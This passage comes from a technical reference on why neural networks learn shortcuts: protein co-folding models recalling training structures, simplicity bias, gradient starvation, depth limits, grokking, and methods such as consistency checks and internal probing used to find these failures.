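### Accuracy on unfamiliar targets

The altered proteins are artificial, but a model that relies on similar training examples should also do worse on real targets that have none. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this with Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures released after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix.

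For each target, they looked for the most similar structure in the training data. Their similarity score multiplies the share of the target's pocket that lines up with the training structure's pocket by the overlap between the two ligands in volume and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket lines up and the ligands overlap by 50%, the score is 40 out of 100. They counted a prediction as correct if the RMSD was below 2 Å and the model also reproduced the distances between ligand and protein well.

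All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. To test whether the unfamiliar targets were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a control with a conventional docking program, which uses a physics-based score to fit a ligand into a given protein shape. Given the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket even for unfamiliar targets, but often misplaced the ligand within it.

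Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the ligand's position directly from the most similar training structure and adjusting it slightly to fit. Judged by RMSD alone, this came close to AlphaFold 3 on familiar targets. The result shows how well a model could do on such targets by recall, though the method isn't practical because finding the most similar structure required knowing the correct one.

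More recent models show a similar gap. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) tested several on FoldBench, a general benchmark, and on the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses, using the same standard of success.

| Model | FoldBench | Least familiar targets in Runs N' Poses |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix (newer version) | 62.7% | 21.1% |

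Some of the successes on unfamiliar targets may also depend on familiar ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the correct predictions for targets with low similarity to the training data mostly involved molecules such as those related to ATP, which appear in many different proteins in that data, while drug-like molecules usually appear in only a few.

### Do newer models do better?

Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1, so more of the test targets were familiar to it. But Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on targets with a given level of similarity to the training data. *Boltz-1 as a force field* argues that the networks' design is part of the problem, because Boltz-1 encodes the distances between atoms in a way that makes physical energies hard to learn.

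The largest reported advance is IsoDDE, a system announced in February by Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind. It was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar targets in Runs N' Poses. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls it "a major advance" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but points out that outsiders know nothing of the details.

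The announcement doesn't mention altered pockets, and no published result appears to show a newer model clearly doing better on them. Success on unfamiliar targets would show that a model can predict without a close example, but not that it can disregard a close example that no longer applies, which is what the altered proteins test.

Boltz-2's placements do depend somewhat on what is already in a pocket. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examined a protein with two pockets and a ligand that can bind in either. Boltz-2 put the ligand in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second drug that fills the main pocket, Boltz-2 put the ligand in the other pocket 99.99% of the time. These placements agree with experiments, but the training data included structures of both arrangements, so the model could be reproducing memorized structures.

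Another of Hasyim's tests gave a result that is harder to explain by physics. In experiments, a small protein called chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded shape. The model predicted the right structure but greatly overestimated its stability.

### When the failure matters

One reply to Masters and colleagues is that their test is unfair. Nature rarely changes 11 amino acids in a pocket at once, and the Protein Data Bank contains little information about ligands that fail to bind, since it records structures that scientists managed to measure. The models also have to place the ligand somewhere, and the old pocket may be a reasonable guess if no other site is attractive. Finally, the researchers checked the predictions against simulations, not against experiments on the altered proteins.

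A model should give low confidence scores to predictions it has little basis for, but these scores are unreliable even on ordinary targets. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, studied seven models on Runs N' Poses. When a model's 25 predictions for a target included both right and wrong ones, the prediction with the highest confidence in the ligand's placement was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one picked at random. Agreement among the 25 was a better sign that a prediction was right. It might not help with an altered protein, though, because if a model always returns the ligand to its old pocket, its predictions will agree even though they are wrong.

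A better reply is that a model can be useful without having learned the physics. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity score above 50, so recall works for much of what scientists measure. AlphaFold 2, which predicts proteins without ligands, is a precedent. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, early tests suggested that its structures were worse than measured ones for predicting how ligands bind. But when researchers used both to search for new ligands, they found similar numbers of equally good ones.

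In drug design, the risk depends on how new the molecule and its binding site are. Recalling training structures is most useful for a close variant of a known drug, but even a small chemical change can alter how a molecule binds. Škrinjar and colleagues describe a case in which all the models built part of a ligand as its mirror image, although the input specified the correct form. The error may have come from a similar ligand in the training data. The risk is greater for drugs meant to bind outside the usual pocket. Hasyim cites several studies in which models placed such molecules in the usual pocket anyway.

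Companies also use these models to pick out the minority of molecules in a large collection that bind to a protein. Memorized training examples are of little help if they lead a model to treat every molecule like a known ligand. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 was excellent at this task for one protein and worse than basic docking for another. The model tended to do better when the true binders resembled compounds in a database that supplied much of its training data.

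Of the practical uses of these models, predicting the effects of mutations is the most similar to the test by Masters and colleagues. A mutation that changes the binding pocket can make a tumor resistant to a drug, and a model that recognizes the protein and returns its usual structure will miss the change. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured structures of proteins that differ by a single amino acid. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predicted the size of the structural change with limited accuracy, and they did worst on the mutations that changed the structure most.

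## Why training settles on a rule that is only usually right

Researchers usually give one of four reasons why a network keeps a shortcut. The inputs that expose the shortcut may be too rare to affect training much. The network may learn an easy rule first, after which training does little to push it toward a harder one. The intended rule may need more layers than the network has. Or the training data may leave out whole kinds of situations. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but some experiments change one factor and hold the others fixed, so the reasons can be tested against the cases.

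### How much rare inputs count

Training reduces the average loss, so a type of input matters in proportion to how often it occurs. Let p be the share of inputs with a rare structure, L their average loss, and l the average loss on typical inputs. The rare inputs then supply this share of the total loss:

pL / (pL + (1 − p)l)

The usual loss for choosing among answers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. L = 3 means this probability is about 5%, and l = 0.05 means it is about 95%. The table also shows the share for a much smaller l.

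| Frequency of the rare inputs (p) | Share of the loss if l = 0.05 | Share of the loss if l = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 86% |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 0.00001 | 0.06% | 6% |

Once a network gets typical inputs almost perfectly right, it has little left to improve except the rare ones. A network can reach this point in addition, because every sum has a single correct answer and the loss on ordinary sums can fall close to zero. In Go, however, KataGo's value head predicts who will win, and the winner of an even game stays uncertain for a long time, so even a perfect network would have a substantial loss on typical positions. Rings would then remain a tiny part of the total loss however long training lasted. This may be one reason why small networks learned most long carries while KataGo went on misjudging rings.

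Rare inputs have somewhat less influence on training than their share of the loss suggests. With cross-entropy, an example pushes on the network's output with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network gives the right answer, so the push never exceeds 1, however large the loss. For p = 0.001 and the losses in the first column, rare inputs supply about 2% of the total push but 6% of the loss. Their influence could still be larger than 2%, because inputs that share a structure may all push the same way, while the pushes from typical inputs partly cancel.

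Making the rare inputs more common usually helps, which is good evidence that rarity matters. BERT stopped relying on shared words after researchers enlarged its training set by 8% with suitable sentence pairs. But rarity can't be the only cause. When the task was to recall the last written bit, a recurrent network made no errors on strings that transformers sometimes got wrong, although long gaps were just as rare in its training data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can do worse on one group of examples, even when all groups are equally common, because that group is harder for it to learn.

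### Relying on the simplest clue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, removed frequency as a factor by putting an easy clue and many hard ones in every example. Each example was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. The easy clue was a number that was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separated the classes. Each hard clue was a number whose range was divided into five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one clue was enough to classify every example correctly.

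Shah and colleagues tested which clues a trained network used by shuffling a clue's values among the examples, which destroyed its connection with the answer. The network was reduced to guessing when they shuffled the easy clue, but its accuracy and confidence stayed the same when they shuffled all the hard clues together. The result was the same with 249 hard clues. When the researchers removed the easy clue before training, the same kinds of network learned the hard ones and scored 100%, so neither the size of the network nor the amount of data had prevented it from learning them.

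A repeat of the test used images that each combined a handwritten digit and a photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one always came with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Even when Shah and colleagues added noise so that the easy clue was right only 95% of the time, the networks relied on it and didn't use the hard clues, which were always right. They scored about 94% to 95% on new examples but 98.4% to 99.9% on the training examples. They had probably memorized many of the training examples where the easy clue was wrong, which lowered the training loss even though they didn't use the hard clues.

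Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs were an easy clue, a harder clue with three bands, and many numbers of pure noise. After training, the weight on the easy clue was roughly √d times the weight on the harder one, where d is the number of inputs. The harder clue's weight had barely moved from its random starting value.

These clues are artificial and neatly separated. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The definition by cuts is also hard to apply to a procedure shortcut. A Go network that counts liberties twice and one that counts them correctly receive the same stones as input,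 so the simpler rule would have to be the one that takes less computation. Wu plausibly argues that tracking where each liberty came from is harder to learn, but nobody has measured how much harder.

### Gradient starvation

Learning an easy clue need not prevent a network from learning a hard one afterwards. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why the second step often fails to happen. Suppose there are two classes, and let m be the network's output for an example, with its sign chosen so that a positive m means the right class. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example pushes on the output with this strength:

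1 / (1 + eᵐ)

At the start of training, m is about 0 and the push is 0.5. If the easy clue raises m to 5, the push falls to 0.0067, about a 75th of its starting value. The push multiplies the change to every parameter, including those that could have been trained to detect the hard clue, so little error is left for learning that clue.

*Gradient Starvation* proves this effect for a simplified network with two clues whose learning is linked. The stronger one clue is, the less the fully trained network responds to the other. In a small experiment illustrating this, a network with 500 hidden units normally draws a curve to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Neither longer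 training nor several common methods for preventing overfitting restored the curve.

If the explanation is right, keeping m small should let the network learn the hard clue too. An experiment tested this by penalizing large outputs. The network had to tell low digits from high ones in images whose color matched the answer 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible score was 75%.

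| Training | Accuracy when the color usually misleads |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% |
| With the penalty on large outputs | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on images without color | 73.0% |

The network with the penalty had still learned the color. When the researchers showed both networks blank colored images, each scored 9.4%, as expected from a network that relies on color. But the network with the penalty had also learned the shapes, which usually outweighed the color when both were present. This supports the idea that the shortcut causes harm by stopping further learning. As the researchers acknowledge, they used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, so the experiment is better evidence for this explanation than for the penalty's effectiveness as a remedy.

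The term originally referred to frequency. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that a clue present in every example of a class slows the learning of a clue present in only some of them. The 2020 paper tested networks on a photograph collection that combines rarity with an easy clue. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was right 94.6% of the time overall but 40.4% of the time on blond men. A version of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%.

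Starvation and rarity together are a reasonable explanation for the procedure shortcuts. In a Go game without a large loop, counting with or without a check for repeats gives the same total, so training on that game doesn't favor learning the check. Likewise, training on sums with short carries doesn't teach a network to handle long ones. Inputs that expose the error produce large gradients, because the network is confidently wrong about them, but such inputs are very rare. This explanation is an inference, since nobody has measured these gradients in KataGo.

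### Randomness in the training steps

Li and colleagues, who proposed the measure of shortcut bias based on conflicting pairs of inputs, also studied how a network's reliance on a shortcut changes during training. They used evolutionary game theory, which describes how strategies spread through a population as more players adopt the successful ones. In their model, each training example is a player that pushes the network towards either the right feature or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff gains players.

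Networks first learn the features that account for most of the variation in the data, which tends to give the shortcut a head start. In colored images of digits, color accounted for 25.4% of the variation and the difference between low and high digits for 16.6%. In the model, the outcome then depends on batch size. If every step uses all the data, the majority determines the direction, and the few players using the right feature gain little and switch to the shortcut. If each step uses a small random batch, these players make up a larger share of the batches that contain them than of the whole population, so they can do well enough for their strategy to spread.

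Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network trained with full batches comes to rely on the shortcut, while one trained with small batches comes to rely on the right feature. In an experiment on colored digits, training on batches of 128 gave 98.06% accuracy on an ordinary test, and training on all the data at once gave 97.10%. After small-batch training, examples of the same digit had similar effects on the parameters, while after full-batch training, examples of the same color did.

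The proof assumes that the network already has separate parts for the right feature and the shortcut. That is a strong assumption for colored digits and an even stronger one for counting liberties in Go, where the right rule and the shortcut would share most of their steps. Networks are usually trained on small batches and still routinely learn shortcuts, so the randomness from small batches can at best weaken the tendency to learn them.

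### When the intended rule needs too many layers

A network may also settle on a shortcut because some training examples are too hard for it to solve properly. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with lines joining some of them. The network has to predict whether a path along the lines connects each pair of nodes.

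The matrix A describes the graph. Its entry for nodes i and j is 1 if a line joins them or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The same entry in A² is positive if one can get from i to j in at most two steps. Aᵏ covers paths of up to k steps, so a high enough power shows whether any two nodes are connected.

A transformer can compute high powers quickly. An attention layer uses its input three times, as queries, keys and values, so a layer that receives Aᵏ can produce Aᵏ × Aᵏ × Aᵏ = A³ᵏ. Each layer therefore triples the distance:

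longest path covered by L layers = 3ᴸ

Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can be right on every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, which is 3 steps for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three. They also prove that if its weights are not negative, it must fail on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. Trained networks behaved as predicted even without the restriction on weights. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances.

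But networks that could represent the method did not always learn it. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of being joined. The transformers got almost every new random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though no path in such a chain is longer than nine steps. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with every node joined to all the others in its group. Adding layers did not solve the problem.

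The networks had learned to count each node's lines. In a random graph, two nodes that each have many lines usually belong to the same large cluster, so a network can predict that they are connected without looking for a path. In the two tightly joined groups, every node has nine lines, so the rule wrongly predicts that nodes in different groups are connected. In the two chains, every node has one or two lines, so the count is almost useless for telling which chain a node is in.

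Ye and colleagues show that the weights of their simplified transformer divide into a part that follows lines and a part that counts them. Both parts grow at first, because both help with easy pairs. What happens next depends on the training graphs:

- Graphs with separate pieces weaken the counting part, because it predicts connections that don't exist.
- Graphs with connected nodes more than 3ᴸ steps apart strengthen it. The part that follows lines can't reach that far, so only counting can reduce the loss on those pairs.

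This suggests removing the examples that are too hard from the training data. When the researchers trained the same ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs with distances of up to nine, it handled the two chains correctly and improved on the two tightly joined groups. In a one-layer version of the simplified transformer, the part that follows lines came to make up nearly all of the weights.

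Training graphs can also be too easy. The one-layer network can cover three steps, but after training on graphs with distances of at most two, it failed on chains that required three. When the training graphs included distances of four, it struggled even on shorter chains. It did best when the longest training distance was three, although a small share of harder graphs did no harm. Restricting the data doesn't extend the network's limit, so it still fails on longer paths.

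The proofs concern a simplified transformer, and the experiments used graphs of at most 64 nodes. The type of graph may matter too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned to judge almost perfectly whether two nodes in a grid were connected, but did poorly on new graphs made of separate chains, even after training on graphs of that kind. The paper suggests that grids are easier because a network can represent each node by its coordinates.

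Among the cases in this reference, addition best fits the explanation that the network has too few layers. More training on long carries did not lower a one-layer network's final loss, but adding a second layer did. The logic puzzles do not fit this explanation, because BERT has enough layers to solve all of them. For Go, the evidence is against a simple shortage of layers, since a vision transformer misjudged rings even on small boards.

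### What self-play leaves out

Self-play gives KataGo few large rings to learn from. Unlike rare sums, which always come with the right answer, these rings can have misleading labels, because the label is the result of the game. Suppose, for illustration, that a ring can be captured, but the opponent misjudges it too and captures it in only one game out of five. A network that fits these results perfectly will give the ring an 80% chance of survival, which is correct for games between these two players but wrong as a judgment of the position.

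Search limits this problem, because a player that looks ahead will find a capture that is only a few moves away. A network trained on human games also misjudged rings, so self-play isn't necessary for the failure. It is unknown how much of KataGo's error comes from misleading results and how much from having few rings to learn from.

Other kinds of training data have similar gaps. If a structure occurs with frequency p, the expected number of examples containing it in a random sample of N is N × p. Among 1.8 million random five-digit sums, about 80 have a carry that crosses every column, so a network has some examples to learn from. If N × p is far below 1, the sample will probably contain no examples of the structure, and more passes over the same data can't help. The protein archive has a different kind of gap, since it contains few examples of molecules that fail to bind.

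### An exact rule after long training

Networks do sometimes learn a rule that is right on every input. The best-known example is modular addition, in which the answer starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that small networks learning such tasks could go from guessing to perfect accuracy on new examples long after they had memorized the training examples. This delayed generalization is now usually called grokking, after the paper.

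Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned, a one-layer transformer that added two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

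The network represents numbers as rotations. The number a becomes a turn through a/113 of a circle, and adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. For 100 + 50, the total is 150/113 of a circle, which is one full turn plus 37/113, and 37 is the right answer modulo 113. No separate rule is necessary for sums that pass 113, because a full turn ends where it started.

To choose an answer c, the network computes how well a turn by c matches the combined turn, using this quantity:

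cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, but with a single value of k, the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The closest wrong answers differ for each value, so only the right answer scores 1 on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these five components from the output, performance dropped sharply. When they removed everything else, performance improved slightly.

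The change inside the network was more gradual than it appeared from outside. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mainly memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method gradually took over on the training examples, while accuracy on new ones stayed low. Over the next few thousand passes, the memorized answers faded and accuracy on new pairs rose.

Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking the parameters. Memorizing thousands of separate answers requires larger parameters than the rotation method does. Without weight decay or a similar method, their networks never learned the general rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the process as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing mechanism. It notes that this account correctly predicted that a network could also revert from the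 general rule to memorizing.

The amount of weight decay seems to strongly affect whether a network learns the general rule. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Some networks only memorized, some learned the general rule, some learned the training examples and then lost them, and some never learned them at all. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that weight decay works only within a narrow range, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that the wave pattern in the weights forms only when weight decay is above a certain amount. But *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which networks generalize late without any weight decay, so it may not be necessary in general.

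Modular addition differs in several ways from the cases in which networks kept a shortcut. All pairs are equally common, so a random 30% of them includes every number many times and leaves out no particular structure. The exact method fits in one layer. No obvious simple rule gets most of the answers right, and the main alternative to the exact method is memorization, which becomes harder with every added example.

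A rough calculation shows why the last condition matters. Suppose training minimizes the loss plus a penalty on large parameters, and the intended rule costs C more in penalty than a shortcut that fails only on the rare inputs. If the intended rule would reduce the loss on those inputs from L to l, switching to it lowers the total only if

p(L − l) > C

With p = 0.001, L = 3 and l = 0.05, the left side is about 0.003. The same pressure towards small parameters that prevents memorization can therefore preserve a shortcut, if the shortcut needs smaller parameters than the correct rule. The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. Weight decay did not make Shah and colleagues' networks use the hard clues, and it did not restore the curved boundary between the two crescents.

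In the evolutionary-game account, using all the training data at every step favors the shortcut. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition this way, and it still learned the exact rule. This doesn't contradict the account, because the alternative in their experiment was memorization rather than a rule that is usually right. But it shows that small random batches aren't always needed to learn an exact rule.

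### Which causes fit which cases

| Case | Causes with direct support | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rings in Go | Rarity: training on more rings removed many of the errors | That the wrong rule is easier to learn; that self-play results hide the danger |
| Parity | Rarity: accuracy was lower for less common counts. Architecture: a recurrent network made no errors | Why transformers settle on counting |
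| Recalling the last written bit | Rarity: adding unusual strings removed most errors. Architecture: a recurrent network made none | Which weakness of attention causes which errors |
| Long carries in small networks | Too few layers: a second layer greatly reduced errors | How much rarity matters once there are enough layers |
| Sentences with shared words | Rarity: adding 8% more pairs corrected the errors targeted | That starvation kept BERT from using grammar |
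| Logic puzzles | Misleading cues in common puzzles: balancing one of them helped | That easy cues starved the full method |
| Altered protein pockets | None tested by changing the training data | That familiar proteins and missing examples of non-binding are to blame |

The rarity of examples that break the shortcut is the best-supported cause, partly because it is the easiest to test. Researchers can add such examples and measure the result, but they can't easily make the intended rule simpler without changing the task. Even when adding examples works, rarity may not be the only cause. The added examples would also help a network that started with a bias towards a simpler rule, because they increase that rule's training loss.

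The rarity of exceptions can explain why the same training data allowed the 100 copies of BERT to learn such different rules. Since the exceptions were equally rare for every copy, some other factor must have led one copy to learn a better rule than another.

The logic puzzles are the clearest evidence against rarity as a general explanation. The number of rules helped predict the answer in ordinary puzzles, and the networks failed when that relation changed, not just when a puzzle had an unusual structure. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation fit this result better. A cue that is easy to count lowers the loss early, which weakens the gradient for learning the full method. To test this, researchers could penalize large outputs while training on the puzzles, as in the experiment with colored digits, and check whether the network then does better on puzzles from a different source.

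## How such failures are found

A tester who suspects that a certain structure breaks a network can test for that directly, but otherwise has to search. Five methods have exposed or helped explain the shortcuts in this reference, and they differ in how much the tester must know beforehand.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it means if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| Training an adversary | An automatic way to score results, and many runs of the network | This search, with this much training, found nothing to exploit |
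| Changing one feature | A suspected feature, and how the right answer should change | The network handles that change correctly on those inputs |
| Building a test set by structure | A suspected rule, and valid inputs on which it is wrong | The network doesn't follow that rule on those kinds of input |
| Checking consistency | Inputs that must get matching answers | The answers match, though they could all be wrong |
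| Reading the internals | Access to the network's internal values, and a guess at what they represent | The suspected mechanism is absent, or exists in a form the tester didn't look for |

### Searching for errors and testing suspicions

Training an adversary requires the least prior insight into a model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues did not know about KataGo's weakness to rings of stones until their adversary found it. The method suits Go because the rules determine who won, but it doesn't suit protein models because confirming each suspected error could take a laboratory experiment.

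An adversary exposes only weaknesses it can exploit to win, so a Go program such as Leela Zero can misjudge rings of stones and still seldom lose because of it.

Changing one feature of an input gives better evidence about the cause. If KataGo judges the position correctly again after one stone is changed to open the ring, the ring is clearly involved in the failure. But someone has to suspect the ring first, and in this case the suspicion came from the adversary's games. The method is less conclusive when the change also alters the right answer. This happened with the altered binding sites, where the researchers had to estimate the new answer by simulation.

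A test set built around particular sentence structures, such as HANS, can measure how often a suspected rule causes errors. If a network correctly classifies all 1,000 test sentences from one template, its error rate on that template is probably below 0.3%, since a network with that rate would get all 1,000 right only 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The result may not carry over to other templates. Even the copies of BERT that did best on sentences with swapped subject and object failed on nearly all passive sentences.

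### Two routes to the same place

Consistency checks compare a network's answers with one another, so the tester needs to know only which inputs are equivalent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents such checks for networks that produce sequences. The checks were tried on transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets.

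Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The researchers generated three sets of routes between real pickup and drop-off points: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. On ordinary tests, nearly 100% of the next turns produced by the transformers trained on these sets were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

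Legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Different positions allow the same moves until a column fills up.

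The taxi check therefore looks further ahead. Let C(s) be the set of all legal continuations after a route s. If two routes s₁ and s₂ end at the same intersection and have the same destination, then

C(s₁) = C(s₂)

because the way the taxi came has no effect on where it can go next. If the routes end at different intersections, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other. That continuation may be several turns long, which is why a check of single turns can miss the difference.

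To apply this, the researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the transformer gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They then calculated three scores. The first is how often the transformer accepted the same continuations after two routes to the same place. The other two scores compare routes that end in different places. Recall is the share of continuations valid from only one of the two places that the transformer also accepted only from that place. Precision is the share of continuations the transformer accepted from only one place that are in fact valid only from there.

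| Training routes | Same place: same continuations | Different places: precision | Different places: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues added detours to test whether this mattered in use. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached, then let it continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

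| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A single detour seems to have been enough to make the transformer trained on shortest routes fail. When detours replaced 1% of turns, its share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of routes would contain a detour at that rate. None of the taxi routes in its training data left the shortest path. The transformer trained on random walks, which contain all kinds of turns, did far better, though its share of valid routes fell to 51% when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

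The consistency checks also revealed a difference between two transformers trained on the board game Othello that had performed similarly on ordinary tests. The model trained on championship games did poorly on the checks and failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The model trained on artificially generated games did well on both.

### A correct map and a lost position

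Inconsistent answers prove that a model has a fault but don't identify it. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by the transformer trained on random walks. The map contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the transformer was far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the same transformer's internal values. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from these values with at least 90% accuracy. They could also change the position the values represented by subtracting the pattern for the current intersection and adding the pattern for one next to the destination. The transformer chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used the patterns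 of random intersections.

The transformer thus had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on it. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the one for the true position grows weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then dominate and lead to an illegal turn. Situations that met both conditions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary routes and 5.4% of those in the test that produced the faulty map.

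When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the score for routes to the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of its position explains part of the transformer's inconsistency. This explanation fits the other two transformers less well, because the researchers could read the position this accurately for only 13% of intersections in the one trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with altered street lengths.

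More training also improved the results. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time, and one also trained to predict its own next internal state did so 95% of the time. But when two routes led to the same place, the first transformer gave identical continuations in only 65% of cases and the second in 71%, a weakness that the detour test alone would not have revealed.

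### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can do its task almost perfectly without learning the general law its designers hoped it would learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. The model predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

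The orbits came from Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ depends on the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

To test whether the transformer had learned to represent masses and distances, the researchers trained it further to predict forces. If it had, it should have needed few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

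The researchers then trained the transformer on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law when the predictions came from a model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, so the search method did not cause the errors.

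Vafa and colleagues also describe a general version of this test, the inductive bias probe. The tester specifies the state that should determine the answers, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board, then invents many small tasks that depend only on this state and trains a copy of the network on each. If the network has learned to represent its inputs in terms of the state, it should treat inputs with the same state alike and usually distinguish inputs with different states.

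In one experiment, the inputs were lists of steps to the left or right along a line of five places, and the state was the resulting position. A transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for treating lists that ended at the same position alike, and an LSTM scored 0.78. Networks trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. The differences between such boards had mattered little for predicting legal moves, but they matter for a new task such as determining which player has more pieces.

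Whether the orbit transformer learned a shortcut depends on what its designers wanted it to do. The planets in the simulation don't attract one another, so each follows an ellipse, and a network can correctly predict a planet's position by continuing the curve. This method counts as a shortcut if the designers also wanted the network to answer other questions about motion.

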